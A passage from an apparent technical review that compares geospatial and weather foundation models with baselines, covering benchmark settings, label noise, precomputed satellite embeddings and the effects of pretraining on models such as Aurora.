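| Scale-MAE | MAE | +0.8 | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| RemoteCLIP | CLIP | +1.5 | +1.7 | saw these images in pretraining |
| SatMAE | MAE | −1.2 | −6.5 | −8.8 |
| DINOv3-SAT | DINOv3 | −1.6 | −12.4 | −22.5 |

Three of the satellite models generally beat their counterparts and two lost to them. The most informative comparison is between SatMAE and Scale-MAE, which are masked autoencoders of the same size trained on the same collection of satellite images. Scale-MAE also takes as input how much ground each pixel covers, and its decoder reconstructs coarse and fine detail separately. Whether satellite images helped therefore depended on the training method. Agrawal and colleagues tested only one version of each model, so they could not tell which part of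 the method was responsible.

The differences, both gains and losses, were largest with the fewest labels, where developers claim the greatest benefit. Scale-MAE led its counterpart on one dataset by 15.4 points with 1 per cent of the images and by 2.5 points with 50 per cent. DINOv3-SAT trailed DINOv3 on UC Merced by 46.1 points with one image per class and by 8.0 points with half the images.

DINOv3-SAT's poor showing here seems to conflict with its second place in geo-eval-harness. The results differ partly because Agrawal and colleagues used the transformer's single summary vector for each image. When they averaged the vectors of all the patches instead, DINOv3-SAT's score on UC Merced rose from 72.7 to 84.9, while DINOv3 stayed at 95.2. geo-eval-harness averages the patches by default and trains on eight times as many RESISC45 images, and DINOv3-SAT trailed by only 4.0 points in that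 test. Mapping also relies on the patch vectors, which may be why DINOv3-SAT does so much better at it.

Meta's own tests gave a similar result. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the 7-billion-weight version pretrained on web images averaged 81.6 on six satellite classification tasks, against 81.1 for the version pretrained on satellite images, and did better on five of the six. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the image source, because Meta's web collection is more than three times the size of its satellite collection.

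### How much the test settings change the scores

With a shared tool, researchers can also change one setting at a time and measure the effect, as Lehmann and colleagues did for many pairs of model and dataset.

| Change of setting | Average change in score | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe instead of nearest neighbours | +15.3 | −4.3 to +37.0 |
| Normalising with the model's pretraining statistics instead of the dataset's | +1.8 | −14.7 to +37.5 |
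| Tuning the linear probe's penalty instead of using a standard value | +1.6 | −0.8 to +7.8 |
| LoRA instead of a frozen encoder | +1.4 | −1.4 to +7.1 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of a frozen encoder | +1.5 | −1.8 to +7.7 |
| UPerNet decoder instead of U-Net decoder | +0.4 | −1.5 to +3.6 |

The five best models in colour classification had average scores within 1.2 points of one another, so several of these settings matter more than which of the five is used.

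A change that raised every model's score equally would do no harm to a ranking, but the probe does not work that way. Lehmann and colleagues measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The linear-probe and nearest-neighbour rankings had a τ of 0.60, so they ordered about one pair of models in five differently. Panopticon, a satellite model, had an average rank of 5.9 with nearest neighbours and 13.1 with a linear probe. SwinV2-L did better with the linear probe, where its average rank was 15.8 rather than 32.8. A model can therefore look better or worse depending on which probe its developer reports.

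Normalisation has a small effect on average but occasionally a very large one. A 13-band ResNet-50 pretrained on Sentinel-2 images scored 79.1 on EuroSAT when Lehmann and colleagues rescaled each band by the dataset's own average and spread, and 97.6 when they used the statistics from its pretraining. Two papers that differed only in this choice would report scores for this model 18.5 points apart, a larger difference than many of the gaps in the audit.

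The linear probe penalises large weights so that it does not memorise its training images. The best penalty strength depends on the model, and the typical best setting differed by a factor of about 400 between DINOv3-SAT and one of the convolutional DINOv3 models. Any fixed setting would favour some models, so the tool tries 40 settings for each.

The test images also limit how finely anyone can rank the models. Lehmann and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent interval for each score by drawing 200 random samples, with replacement, from each model's test predictions. The ten best classification models form 45 pairs, and the two intervals overlapped in 73 per cent of the 270 comparisons over six datasets. The typical interval ranged from 0.7 points either side of the score on EuroSAT, which has 5,400 test images, to 3.0 points on the forest-loss dataset, which has 993.

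Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, because both models classify the same images. Suppose one model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and another gets the same 600 right plus 25 more. Their intervals would overlap widely, but the second model is clearly better on this test. Lehmann and colleagues did not run the paired tests that would detect such cases. The 73 per cent figure is a reason to distrust small leads in published tables, but it does not show that the ten best models are interchangeable.

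Mapping scores varied less, with a median standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. Full fine-tuning is a bigger source of uncertainty, because Lehmann and colleagues tried it on only ten models. Running it for every model on every dataset would have taken too much compute. The ranking of those ten under full fine-tuning had a τ of 0.69 against their frozen ranking, so about 15 per cent of model pairs swapped order. On average, full fine-tuning raised scores by only 0.1 points more than LoRA did.

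### What a small gain costs per mapped area

To compare the cost of running different models, Lehmann and colleagues estimated the computation needed to map a million square kilometres, about a tenth of the area of the United States:

operations = (area to map / area of one tile) × operations per tile

Each tile in the building-outline test is 512 pixels wide at 0.38 metres per pixel, so it covers a square about 195 metres wide. Covering a million square kilometres takes about 26 million tiles. The smallest convolutional DINOv3 model, ConvNeXt-T, needs roughly 150 billion arithmetic operations per tile, or 4 × 10¹⁸ in total. A GPU that performs 25.6 trillion operations per second would finish in 1.8 days. The most accurate frozen model has an mIoU 0.9 points higher but needs 5.9 times as much computation, which would take 10.6 days.

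Whether 0.9 points is worth nine extra GPU-days depends on the job, but users often don't have to choose between accuracy and computation. Across the 34 models in the mapping comparison, the two were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.11). The small convolutional DINOv3 model ConvNeXt-S ranked above OlmoEarth v1.2 base with about a seventh of the computation. There was a trade-off in the tests on French land cover and field boundaries, where switching to the next good model that needed less computation lowered the score by more than a point. OlmoEarth models were the most accurate on field boundaries, whether the encoder was frozen or adapted.

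The amount of computation depends far more on the resolution of the images than on the model. At 30 metres per pixel, mapping the same area takes between 0.6 and 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, depending on the model, or at most about four minutes on that GPU. At 0.2 metres per pixel, it takes between 7 and 61 days. A user mapping a single Landsat mosaic can therefore pick the most accurate model and ignore how much computation it needs. Computation mainly matters for very sharp images, where models pretrained on photographs already lead. It also matters more when mapping is repeated, since a map that needs weekly images takes 52 times as much computation each year.

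These times are rough because they leave out loading and cutting up the images and assume that every model uses the GPU equally well. In Lehmann and colleagues' speed tests on single images, the large DINOv3 transformer needed 14 times the operations of ConvNeXt-T but took only 3.5 times as long. The real difference in mapping time may therefore be smaller than the difference in operation counts.

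### GEO-Bench-2 and its nine capabilities

geo-eval-harness ranks models on single-date images, so it cannot test whether a model makes good use of a season of crop images. GEO-Bench-2, which Fraccaro and colleagues released in November 2025, includes four datasets with several dates and also covers object detection. Instead of a single overall ranking, it sorts its 19 datasets into nine overlapping groups, called capabilities.

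Fraccaro and colleagues fully fine-tuned 14 models. For most tasks, they tried 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model and dataset, picked the best on validation data and repeated it five times. To combine datasets with different measures, they rescaled each score:

rescaled score = (score − worst model's score) / (best model's score − worst model's score)

They then averaged the middle half of the results in each capability, so that one unusual dataset could not determine the outcome. The table shows the best satellite model and the best photograph-pretrained model for each capability, with their ranks among the 14.

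| Capability | Best satellite model | Best photograph-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Core (a balanced selection) | Clay (1st) | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet (2nd) |
| Pixel-by-pixel maps | Clay (1st) | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet (3rd) |
| Classification | DINOv3-SAT (2nd) | ConvNeXt-L, DINOv3 (1st) |
| Detection | Clay (2nd) | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet (1st) |
| Several dates | TerraMind large (1st) | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet (8th) |
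| Pixels under 10 m | DINOv3-SAT (1st) | ConvNeXt-L, DINOv3 (2nd) |
| Pixels of 10 m or more | TerraMind large (1st) | ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet (2nd) |
| Colour and near infrared | DINOv3-SAT (1st) | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet (2nd) |
| Multispectral | TerraMind large (1st) | ConvNeXt-L, DINOv3 (4th) |

The general pattern agrees with geo-eval-harness. Models built for multispectral satellite images do best when the extra bands matter, while DINOv3 and ImageNet models are best or close to it on sharp colour images. On burn scars and crop types, models given all the bands scored up to 10 per cent higher than those given only colour.

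DINOv3-SAT's first place on sharp images is limited evidence for satellite pretraining, because GEO-Bench-2 did not include the web-pretrained version of the same transformer. The only other DINOv3 model it included was convolutional. When geo-eval-harness compared the two transformers directly, the web-pretrained one did slightly better on aerial and very-high-resolution images.

Models pretrained on satellite images have their clearest lead on tasks that use images from several dates, where the best model pretrained on photographs came eighth. But three of those four datasets also rely on radar or infrared bands, so the lead could come from the bands instead of skill at tracking change over time. The models had little chance to show that skill, because Fraccaro and colleagues encoded each date separately and averaged the results. Averaging discards the order of the dates, so crops that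 green up at different times would look more alike. Using several dates still helped, especially on the crop dataset, where scores fell sharply when the models received only one.

Clay leads the core ranking with 86 million weights, far fewer than its nearest rivals, the ConvNeXt models with 230 and 390 million. Fraccaro and colleagues credit its varied pretraining images and its small patches, which preserve fine detail but take more computation to run.

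Fraccaro and colleagues kept only datasets that clearly separated strong foundation models from baselines, and dropped those where models scored alike. This makes the ranking more useful, but the benchmark will exaggerate how much the choice of model matters on a typical task. Fraccaro also helped develop TerraMind and Prithvi, which came first and second on multispectral tasks, although geo-eval-harness confirms TerraMind's strength on multispectral data.

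Freezing the encoder lowered all scores and reversed the order of more than 20 per cent of model pairs, so Fraccaro and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning. Like geo-eval-harness, GEO-Bench-2 has no U-Net trained from scratch. Its weakest baseline, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, came last in five of the nine capabilities.

### Training on faulty labels

A ResNet-50 did much better in a test that Saif and colleagues ran with labels of the kind that mapping agencies often have. Labels may come from an old land-cover map, or from volunteers who missed some buildings. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, fine-tuned nine encoders on clean and deliberately damaged labels. They used ten datasets, nine of them for the main comparison. They damaged the labels in four ways: shifting them in a random direction, making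 them coarser, loosening the outlines and leaving objects out. They set each kind of damage so that the faulty labels had an mIoU of about 0.70 against the clean ones, and they tested every model on clean labels. The cost of the errors is

drop = mIoU after training on clean labels − mIoU after training on faulty labels

Two satellite models, DOFA and TerraMind, had a similar average drop to an ImageNet ResNet-50 on five of the nine datasets, meaning that the 90 per cent interval for the difference between the drops lay entirely within 3 points either way. The satellite models lost less on two of the other datasets, and the ResNet-50 lost less on the remaining two. One of those two was radar floods, where the ResNet-50 lost less only because its score was already too low to fall much further. DINOv3 and DINOv3-SAT were equivalent on eight of the nine datasets, and the result for the ninth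 was inconclusive.

These figures describe how much label errors hurt performance, not how accurate the models are. The 3-point margin is generous, because the average drop on French land cover was only 4.7 points. When Saif and colleagues used a margin of 20 per cent of each dataset's drop, the satellite models and the ResNet-50 were equivalent on only one dataset, and the two DINOv3 models were equivalent on four. The researchers found equivalence on burn scars only after adding three training runs, because the first five were inconclusive.

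The table gives accuracy on two of the datasets after training on clean labels, with the average drop from faulty labels in brackets.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Burn scars, mIoU | French land cover, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi, 300 million weights | Landsat and Sentinel-2 | 88.6 (13.0) | 39.4 (5.2) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 88.3 (15.1) | 44.5 (4.2) |
| ResNet-50 | Sentinel-2 | 88.2 (16.9) | 42.5 (4.2) |
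| TerraMind large | Several satellite sensors | 86.3 (12.7) | 40.5 (5.2) |
| DOFA large | Several satellite sensors | 85.5 (17.3) | 47.5 (4.3) |
| DINOv3 | Web photographs | 81.8 (13.8) | 50.7 (3.5) |
| DINOv3-SAT | Colour satellite | 77.0 (18.1) | 52.4 (6.3) |
| Same transformer as DINOv3 | None (random weights) | 69.0 (8.5) | 27.5 (2.5) |

On burn scars, the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 88.3, ahead of TerraMind and DOFA and almost level with Prithvi, which was pretrained on the same kind of satellite images as those in the burn-scar dataset. Saif and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 all six bands and fine-tuned every weight, so it could learn to use the infrared ones. A ResNet-50 pretrained on Sentinel-2 images did no better than the ImageNet one. For this task, access to the infrared bands seems to matter more than satellite pretraining, a question the flood results in geo-eval-harness left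 open.

Pretraining itself still helped a great deal, as the last row shows. The transformer with random weights trailed the two DINOv3 models by 8 to 13 points on burn scars and by 23 to 25 on land cover, where it had 1,000 training tiles. However, a transformer that large is an easy baseline to beat with so few labels.

The nine encoders ranked almost the same on faulty labels as on clean ones, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on the two datasets. A user with poor labels can therefore choose an encoder by its accuracy on clean labels and ignore claims about robustness. Improving the labels may be a better use of time than comparing encoders. On burn scars, training on a clean quarter of the tiles beat training on all the tiles with coarse labels by 14.4 points, more than the spread between the eight pretrained encoders. On French land cover, the clean quarter gave no clear advantage.

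## Precomputed satellite embeddings

To use any of the models that Lehmann and colleagues ranked, a mapper has to collect satellite images, prepare them correctly and run a large network over them. Since 2025, several developers have done this work in advance by running their model once over the planet's land and publishing the embeddings, one vector for each 10-metre pixel and year. Users download the vectors for their region and train a small classifier on them. Carini and Morrissey (2026), in *A Primer for Earth Data Embeddings*, point out that people often confuse pretraining a model with generating embeddings from it, although the model learns nothing new when it generates embeddings. Users of published embeddings cannot fine-tune the model or choose its input images, so they depend entirely on what the developer's model captured.

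### A crop map from 196 points

AlphaEarth's tests include a set of Ethiopian crop labels with 49 training points for each of four classes. The user looks up each point in the published layer for the year of the label and copies its vector of 128 numbers. The resulting table has 196 rows and 128 columns, and takes up about 25 kilobytes at one byte per number.

The user then fits a linear classifier, which has 4 × (128 + 1) = 516 weights, and applies it to every pixel in the region. A region of 10,000 square kilometres has 100 million pixels, so its embeddings take up 12.8 gigabytes. The classifier needs 512 multiplications per pixel. Tseng, Bastani and colleagues (2026) report in *OlmoEarth v1.3* that computing embeddings takes 308 billion operations for a window of 16 by 16 pixels, or about 1.2 billion per pixel. The user therefore does less than a millionth of the total computation.

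With 129 weights per class and only 196 points, the classifier usually needs a penalty on large weights, like the linear probes in geo-eval-harness. Ridge regression minimises

sum over points of (target − score)² + λ × sum of *w*²

where the target records whether the point belongs to the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tseng and colleagues tested three sets of embeddings on the Ethiopian points. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so guessing would score 25.

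| Classifier | AlphaEarth (64 numbers) | TESSERA v2 (128) | OlmoEarth v1.3 (128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, λ = 0 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 63.6 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 73.8 |
| Small neural network | 71.9 | 80.4 | 75.9 |

AlphaEarth ranks first when the classifier is trained without a penalty, but last when a penalty is added, probably because its shorter vectors leave fewer weights to overfit. OlmoEarth's score varied by 12 points depending on the classifier, so even this simple way of using a foundation model needs some tuning.

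### Three ways to compress a year

AlphaEarth, released in July 2025, takes a series of dated images from Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and the start and end dates of the period to summarise. Its layers pass information between neighbouring pixels and between dates, and the output is 64 numbers. During pretraining, a decoder receives those numbers and a date within the period, and must reproduce what each sensor measured at that time, so the numbers must describe how the place changed during that period. The training data also include land-cover and elevation records, and Brown and colleagues aligned the embeddings with Wikipedia articles and species records from the same locations.

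Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *TESSERA*, a project led from the University of Cambridge and accepted at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, process each pixel without its neighbours. For each pixel and year, the training program draws two random selections of 40 usable dates from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. One transformer reads the radar series and another the optical series, and a small network merges their outputs into 128 numbers. The loss, from a method called Barlow Twins, is

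L = sum over *i* of (1 − C*ᵢᵢ*)² + 0.005 × sum over *i* ≠ *j* of C*ᵢⱼ*²

Here C*ᵢⱼ* is the correlation, across a batch of pixels, between output *i* for the first selection of dates and output *j* for the second. These outputs come from a temporary network that expands the 128 numbers to 16,384. The first term falls when both selections give the same output, so the embedding should not depend on which days were cloudy. The second term penalizes pairs of outputs that carry the same information.

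OlmoEarth v1.3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, comes from the model family that did best on multispectral maps in Lehmann and colleagues' ranking. It divides the year into twelve 30-day periods and builds one mosaic per period from each of Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat, using the least cloudy optical images first. A vision transformer processes the mosaics, and an attention layer merges the months and sensors with weights that depend on the content, so radar can count for more in a cloudy month. A linear layer then shrinks the result from 768 numbers to 128. The model is trained so that the first 64 also work on their own, which lets users halve their storage.

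Like SatlasNet, OlmoEarth v1.3 learns partly from labels made by others. Tseng and colleagues trained the merged vectors to reproduce existing maps of land cover, cropland and US crop types, among others. This raised validation mIoU for French crops from 51.3 to 58.4. Some of the model's strength on crops may therefore come from existing crop maps.

The final pretraining run would cost about $2,720 in rented GPU time, according to Ai2's release announcement, *OlmoEarth v1.3*. The first OlmoEarth base model cost $15,060 by the same measure. The new figure is for about 540 GPU-hours and excludes earlier experiments and the computation of the embeddings. At 1.2 billion operations per pixel, one year of embeddings for all land outside Antarctica needs about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. On the GPU that Lehmann and colleagues assumed, that would take very roughly 18,000 GPU-hours, about 30 times as long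 as pretraining.

### The developers' own tests

Brown and colleagues tested AlphaEarth on 15 tasks, from oil palm plantations to evapotranspiration. For each task they drew a small balanced training set and fitted either a nearest-neighbour classifier or a linear model. They compared AlphaEarth with other methods, including Prithvi, Clay and several conventional summaries of the images, such as CCDC, which fits seasonal curves called harmonics to each pixel's time series. AlphaEarth reduced the error by 23.9 per cent on average compared with the best other method on each task. This is a demanding comparison because the best other method varied by task.

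The reduction shrank as labels became scarcer, to 10.4 per cent with ten training samples per class and 4.2 per cent with one. With one sample per class, every method may do too badly for the features to matter much. The tests also favour features that work with very simple classifiers, whereas mappers often use harmonics with random forests, which can combine them in more complicated ways. The tests did not include a network trained from scratch.

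Jaffer and colleagues did include a U-Net, and trained every model on 1, 30 and 100 per cent of the labels. The table shows three of their tasks.

| Task | Labels | U-Net | AlphaEarth | TESSERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species, Germany (F1) | 1% | 40.4 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| Tree species, Germany (F1) | All | 73.3 | 76.9 | 78.0 |
| Crops, France (mIoU) | 1% | 16.4 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| Crops, France (mIoU) | All | 37.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
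| Forest biomass, Finland (error, t/ha) | 1% | 41.7 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| Forest biomass, Finland (error, t/ha) | All | 35.2 | 29.6 | 27.4 |

Both sets of embeddings beat the U-Net in every comparison. On tree species, TESSERA's lead fell from 20 points with 1 per cent of the labels to 5 with all of them. But, as in PANGAEA, a U-Net is a weak baseline for a time series. On biomass, Jaffer and colleagues also compared TESSERA with the winner of a public competition that drew more than 1,000 submissions. With very high biomass values capped, the winning task-specific model had a slightly lower error, 25.9 tonnes per hectare against TESSERA's 26.6, though TESSERA's result is impressive for a general-purpose embedding.

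Ai2 reports that OlmoEarth v1.3's 128-dimensional embeddings outscored both AlphaEarth and TESSERA v2 on 20 of 27 evaluations, and its 64-dimensional embeddings did so on 18. Tseng and colleagues give details for eight of AlphaEarth's tasks. With a 20-nearest-neighbour classifier, the 128-dimensional embeddings beat the better rival on seven of these by 0.1 to 4.7 points, and trailed TESSERA by 7.2 points on the eighth, Ethiopian crops.

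Such tests can show which embedding to download if the user's task resembles those tested, because every embedding is tested with the same labels and classifiers. But the developer also chooses the tasks and the classifier. On French crops, AlphaEarth scored 39.1 in Tseng and colleagues' test with a linear classifier and 51.1 in Jaffer and colleagues' test with a U-Net on top of the embeddings.

Outperforming another embedding also doesn't show that an embedding beats a task-specific model, because the other embedding may be worse than that model. Ai2's own crop benchmark contains an example.

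### PLANTEUR: tropical crops on unseen islands

*PLANTEUR* (Wolters, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) maps seven crop types, including sugarcane, banana and pineapple, in France's overseas territories. The labels come from farmers' declarations, which inspectors audit. Besides the embeddings, the researchers tested two small time-series networks trained from scratch, TSViT (a transformer with 1.7 million weights) and U-TAE (the network from Castiglioni and colleagues' study). In one test, they trained on all the islands and tested on separate areas of the same islands. In another, they trained on four territories and tested on a fifth. They also trained on as few as 10 labelled pixels per class. The table gives mIoU, counting non-crop land as an eighth class.

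| Model | All labels | Unseen territory | 10 pixels per class | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth v1.3, 128 numbers | 36.9 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| TESSERA v2 | 34.2 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEarth | 27.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| TSViT, from scratch | 36.3 | 21.1 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 27.4 |
| U-TAE, from scratch | 35.8 | 21.6 | 5.8 | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| OlmoEarth v1.2, fine-tuned | 40.8 | 25.3 | 22.1 | 28.8 | 28.4 |
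| Map with no crops | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

With all the labels, both networks trained from scratch beat TESSERA v2 and AlphaEarth. Both embeddings scored below 35, while a network with about a million weights scored above 35. OlmoEarth v1.3 beat both networks, but its lead over TSViT was only half a point. Wolters and colleagues chose the learning rate for each set of embeddings from eight values, but ran the two networks with the settings from the networks' original papers. The choice of learning rate changed the scores of the published embeddings by up to 2.3 points.

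OlmoEarth's lead over the better of the two networks grew as labels became scarcer, to 1.4 points with 1,000 pixels per class, 8.6 with 100 and 12.1 with 10. Developers of foundation models predict this pattern. But the lead with the fewest labels is probably too large, because U-TAE scored below a map with no crops, and Wolters and colleagues say that a better training recipe would probably help. Fine-tuning the older OlmoEarth model added 4 points with all the labels and almost nothing with 10 pixels per class.

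On unseen territories, OlmoEarth v1.3 led U-TAE by 2.5 points, but TESSERA and AlphaEarth trailed both networks trained from scratch. Pretraining on a global archive was therefore not enough to make a model transfer well. The results behind the average also varied a lot. Crops cover about half a per cent of Mayotte's test pixels, and no model did noticeably better there than a map with no crops. On Réunion, OlmoEarth's 128-number vectors scored 26.4, while the 768-number vectors they were compressed from scored 13.8. The 2.5-point lead seems fragile when two versions of one model can differ by 12.6 points.

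### Tests by other groups

Few independent studies compare these embeddings with ordinary methods, and even fewer test them against a task-specific time-series network with several amounts of labeled data. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) cite 16 earlier studies that used AlphaEarth's embeddings, but note that many evaluations of geospatial foundation models cover one task in one region.

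Guerrero-Viu, López-Cifuentes and colleagues at the company Xoople come closest in *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026). They compared frozen TESSERA embeddings with U-TAE and U-Nets trained from scratch, running each model five times. They also recomputed the embeddings from shorter periods, which is possible because TESSERA's weights are public. The table gives mIoU on the French crop data and on a worldwide land-cover dataset.

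| Model | Crops, one year of images | Crops, one month | Land cover, one year | Land cover, one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESSERA with a U-Net on top | 58.3 | 35.5 | 42.9 | 40.8 |
| TESSERA with a linear probe | 48.4 | 18.0 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| U-TAE, from scratch | 51.4 | 29.3 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| U-Net on median radar and optical images | 40.0 | 33.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

On land cover, the embeddings gave no advantage when all the labels were used, although Guerrero-Viu and colleagues report a clear advantage when labels were scarce. On crops, TESSERA with a U-Net beat U-TAE by 6.9 points, but TESSERA with a linear probe scored 3 points below U-TAE.

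That 6.9-point lead may be partly due to how U-TAE was trained. Castiglioni and colleagues' U-TAE scored 59.0 on French crop data of the same size, probably the same dataset. Guerrero-Viu and colleagues trained every network with 64 images per weight update, 80 passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.0001, which gave U-TAE about 1,800 updates. U-TAE's original settings use 4 images per update, 100 passes and a learning rate ten times higher, which would give it roughly 36,000 updates. U-TAE also received no radar images, while TESSERA did.

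The one-month columns are relevant because the published products are annual. An annual vector mixes a week-long flood with the other 51 weeks, so it is a poor starting point for mapping that flood. Users who need a shorter period have to run the encoder themselves and lose most of the convenience of precomputed embeddings.

Goyal and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with conventional features at several label counts. The conventional features were median reflectance in six Sentinel-2 bands, four statistics of the vegetation index NDVI, and a harmonic curve fitted to the season. A random forest classified each field. The table gives F1 averaged over crops. The first column covers four crops in US counties left out of training, and the other columns cover maize, rice and wheat.

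| Features | New US county | India, trained on US fields only | India, 5 local fields per class | India, 50 | US, 5 local fields per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Spectral bands | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| NDVI | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Harmonics | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

AlphaEarth won by a wide margin in the United States, but six spectral numbers beat it in India at every label count. When the researchers trained on US fields and tested in India, the AlphaEarth classifier labelled 96 per cent of the fields as maize. NDVI and harmonics transferred much better. (The spectral score of 0.04 is partly an artefact, because the two countries' values were stored in different units.)

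The setup exaggerates the results in both countries. In India, the researchers averaged the embeddings over a square of 2.56 hectares, ten times the size of the average field, but averaged the spectral bands only within the field's outline. The 2021 embeddings also missed the first half of the growing season. In the United States, 98 per cent of the rice fields were in one county and 96 per cent of the wheat fields in another, so an embedding that captures local climate and landscape can help identify the crop from its location. There were also only 15 conventional features, and pooling them all raised the score in new US counties only to 0.49. By comparison, *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) used 1,106 numbers for its raw Sentinel baseline.

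Embeddings had a smaller lead where the conventional features were richer. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) looked for old-growth forest in Romania's Southern Carpathians. They added either embeddings or 22 conventional Sentinel features to terrain and road-distance data, and trained gradient-boosted trees on about 4,800 forest parcels. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks old-growth parcels above others and would be 0.21 for random ranking.

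TESSERA v2 scored 0.84, which was 0.08 above both the Sentinel features and AlphaEarth. When Ratsakatika and colleagues removed every training parcel within 10 kilometres of the test area, TESSERA's score fell to 0.73 and its lead over the Sentinel features fell to 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.11). One of the researchers, Srinivasan Keshav, helped develop TESSERA, which makes the narrow result more credible. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) found a similarly small lead for the diversity of underground fungi. TESSERA explained 50.9 per cent of the variation, 2.3 points more than a set of 90 features computed from the same Sentinel images.

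## Weather models with and without pretraining

Most satellite studies compare a foundation model with a network of another design, which does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Weather researchers have trained the same network twice, starting once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, for air pollution, rainfall, fine-scale maps and the correction of ensemble forecasts. The pretrained network performed better in every case when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights, by margins ranging from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

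### Air pollution from under five years of data

Aurora's air-quality version has to forecast gases and particles that its pretraining data did not contain. Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned it on pollution analyses from October 2017 to May 2022. At this version's 12-hour time step, that is about 3,400 states, a hundredth of the number of hourly weather states in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. The shortage is a little less severe than the dates suggest, because *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, also lists a pollution reanalysis among Aurora's training data.

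Bodnar and colleagues also trained the same network on this task from random weights. The pretrained model did better on every target, by 54 per cent on average. This is the largest average gain reported in any of the weather studies for a new kind of variable. A plausible explanation is that a network starting from random weights has to learn both how the weather moves and how pollutants react from the same short record, while the pretrained one can already forecast the weather.

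The experiment holds the design constant, so the gain comes from the starting weights. But the model trained from scratch was very unlikely to do well, because a network with 1.3 billion weights can easily memorise 3,400 states. Someone without a foundation model would probably train a much smaller network to predict only the pollutants, using winds and temperatures from an existing forecast as input. The 54 per cent lead therefore does not show how much Aurora would gain over that smaller network.

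### The same task data or the same total training

This kind of control also leaves the two networks with very different amounts of training. *Xaurora* (2026) turns a smaller version of Aurora into a generative forecaster, which can produce many plausible forecasts from one starting point. Its developers found that fine-tuning the pretrained network was clearly better across lead times than training from scratch. They warn that a fairer comparison would give the scratch run as many extra samples as the network had processed in pretraining, which they did not have the resources to do.

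If pretraining uses *P* examples and the task supplies *n*, there are two possible comparisons:

- *P* + *n* examples against *n*, which is the choice facing a user who can download the weights
- *P* + *n* examples against *P* + *n*, which is the choice facing a developer who has to pay for all the training

Most published ablations compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch that stops after *n* examples. This choice matters a great deal for Aurora, because its pretraining task is itself weather forecasting. The scratch model is partly a forecaster whose training ended early, and more computation would close some of the gap.

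The objection is weaker for air pollution. Pretraining the 12-hour version of Aurora took at least 2.6 million examples. To match that number with pollution data alone, the model trained from scratch would have to go through its 3,400 states more than 750 times, and it would almost certainly overfit long before the end. More computation cannot make up for the shortage of data, so pretraining on other variables gives more than a head start here.

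### Varying the pretraining data and the size of the network

Bodnar and colleagues tested which pretraining data improved Aurora's forecasts by pretraining it on progressively wider mixtures of data. They scored each version, without fine-tuning, on six-hour forecasts against ERA5 for 2021. Adding climate simulations to ERA5 improved forecasts of almost all variables. Adding archived weather forecasts then improved forecasts of most surface variables, and improved upper-air forecasts mainly at the pressure levels that the new data covered. The version pretrained on the full mixture, which also included the US weather service's analyses, did best overall and forecast extreme surface values better than the version pretrained on ERA5 alone.

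Bodnar and colleagues present this as the main support for the foundation-model approach. It is better evidence than a comparison with another group's model because only the data change. The middle step shows, however, that data covering only some levels improve the forecasts unevenly, so more data do not help every variable. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, calls broad pretraining a different scaling hypothesis from building larger forecasters. It cautions that such pretraining does not guarantee physical consistency or good forecasts of extremes, and may sometimes only carry biases from one task to another. This is a practical concern for Aurora, which learned largely from physical models' simulations.

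The test uses six-hour forecasts, which are a single step of the model, and an improvement there may not persist when the model feeds its own predictions back in for ten days. The baseline is also a very large network to train on one dataset. If the ERA5-only version trained for as long as the full model, on 4.8 million examples, it went through each hourly state about 13 times. A smaller network might overfit less and use ERA5 better, in which case part of the apparent benefit of diverse data comes from giving a large network enough to learn from.

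Bodnar and colleagues also varied the size. With the same GPU time, each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the validation loss by roughly 6 per cent. If *N* is the number of weights, that corresponds to

loss ∝ *N*^(−0.027)

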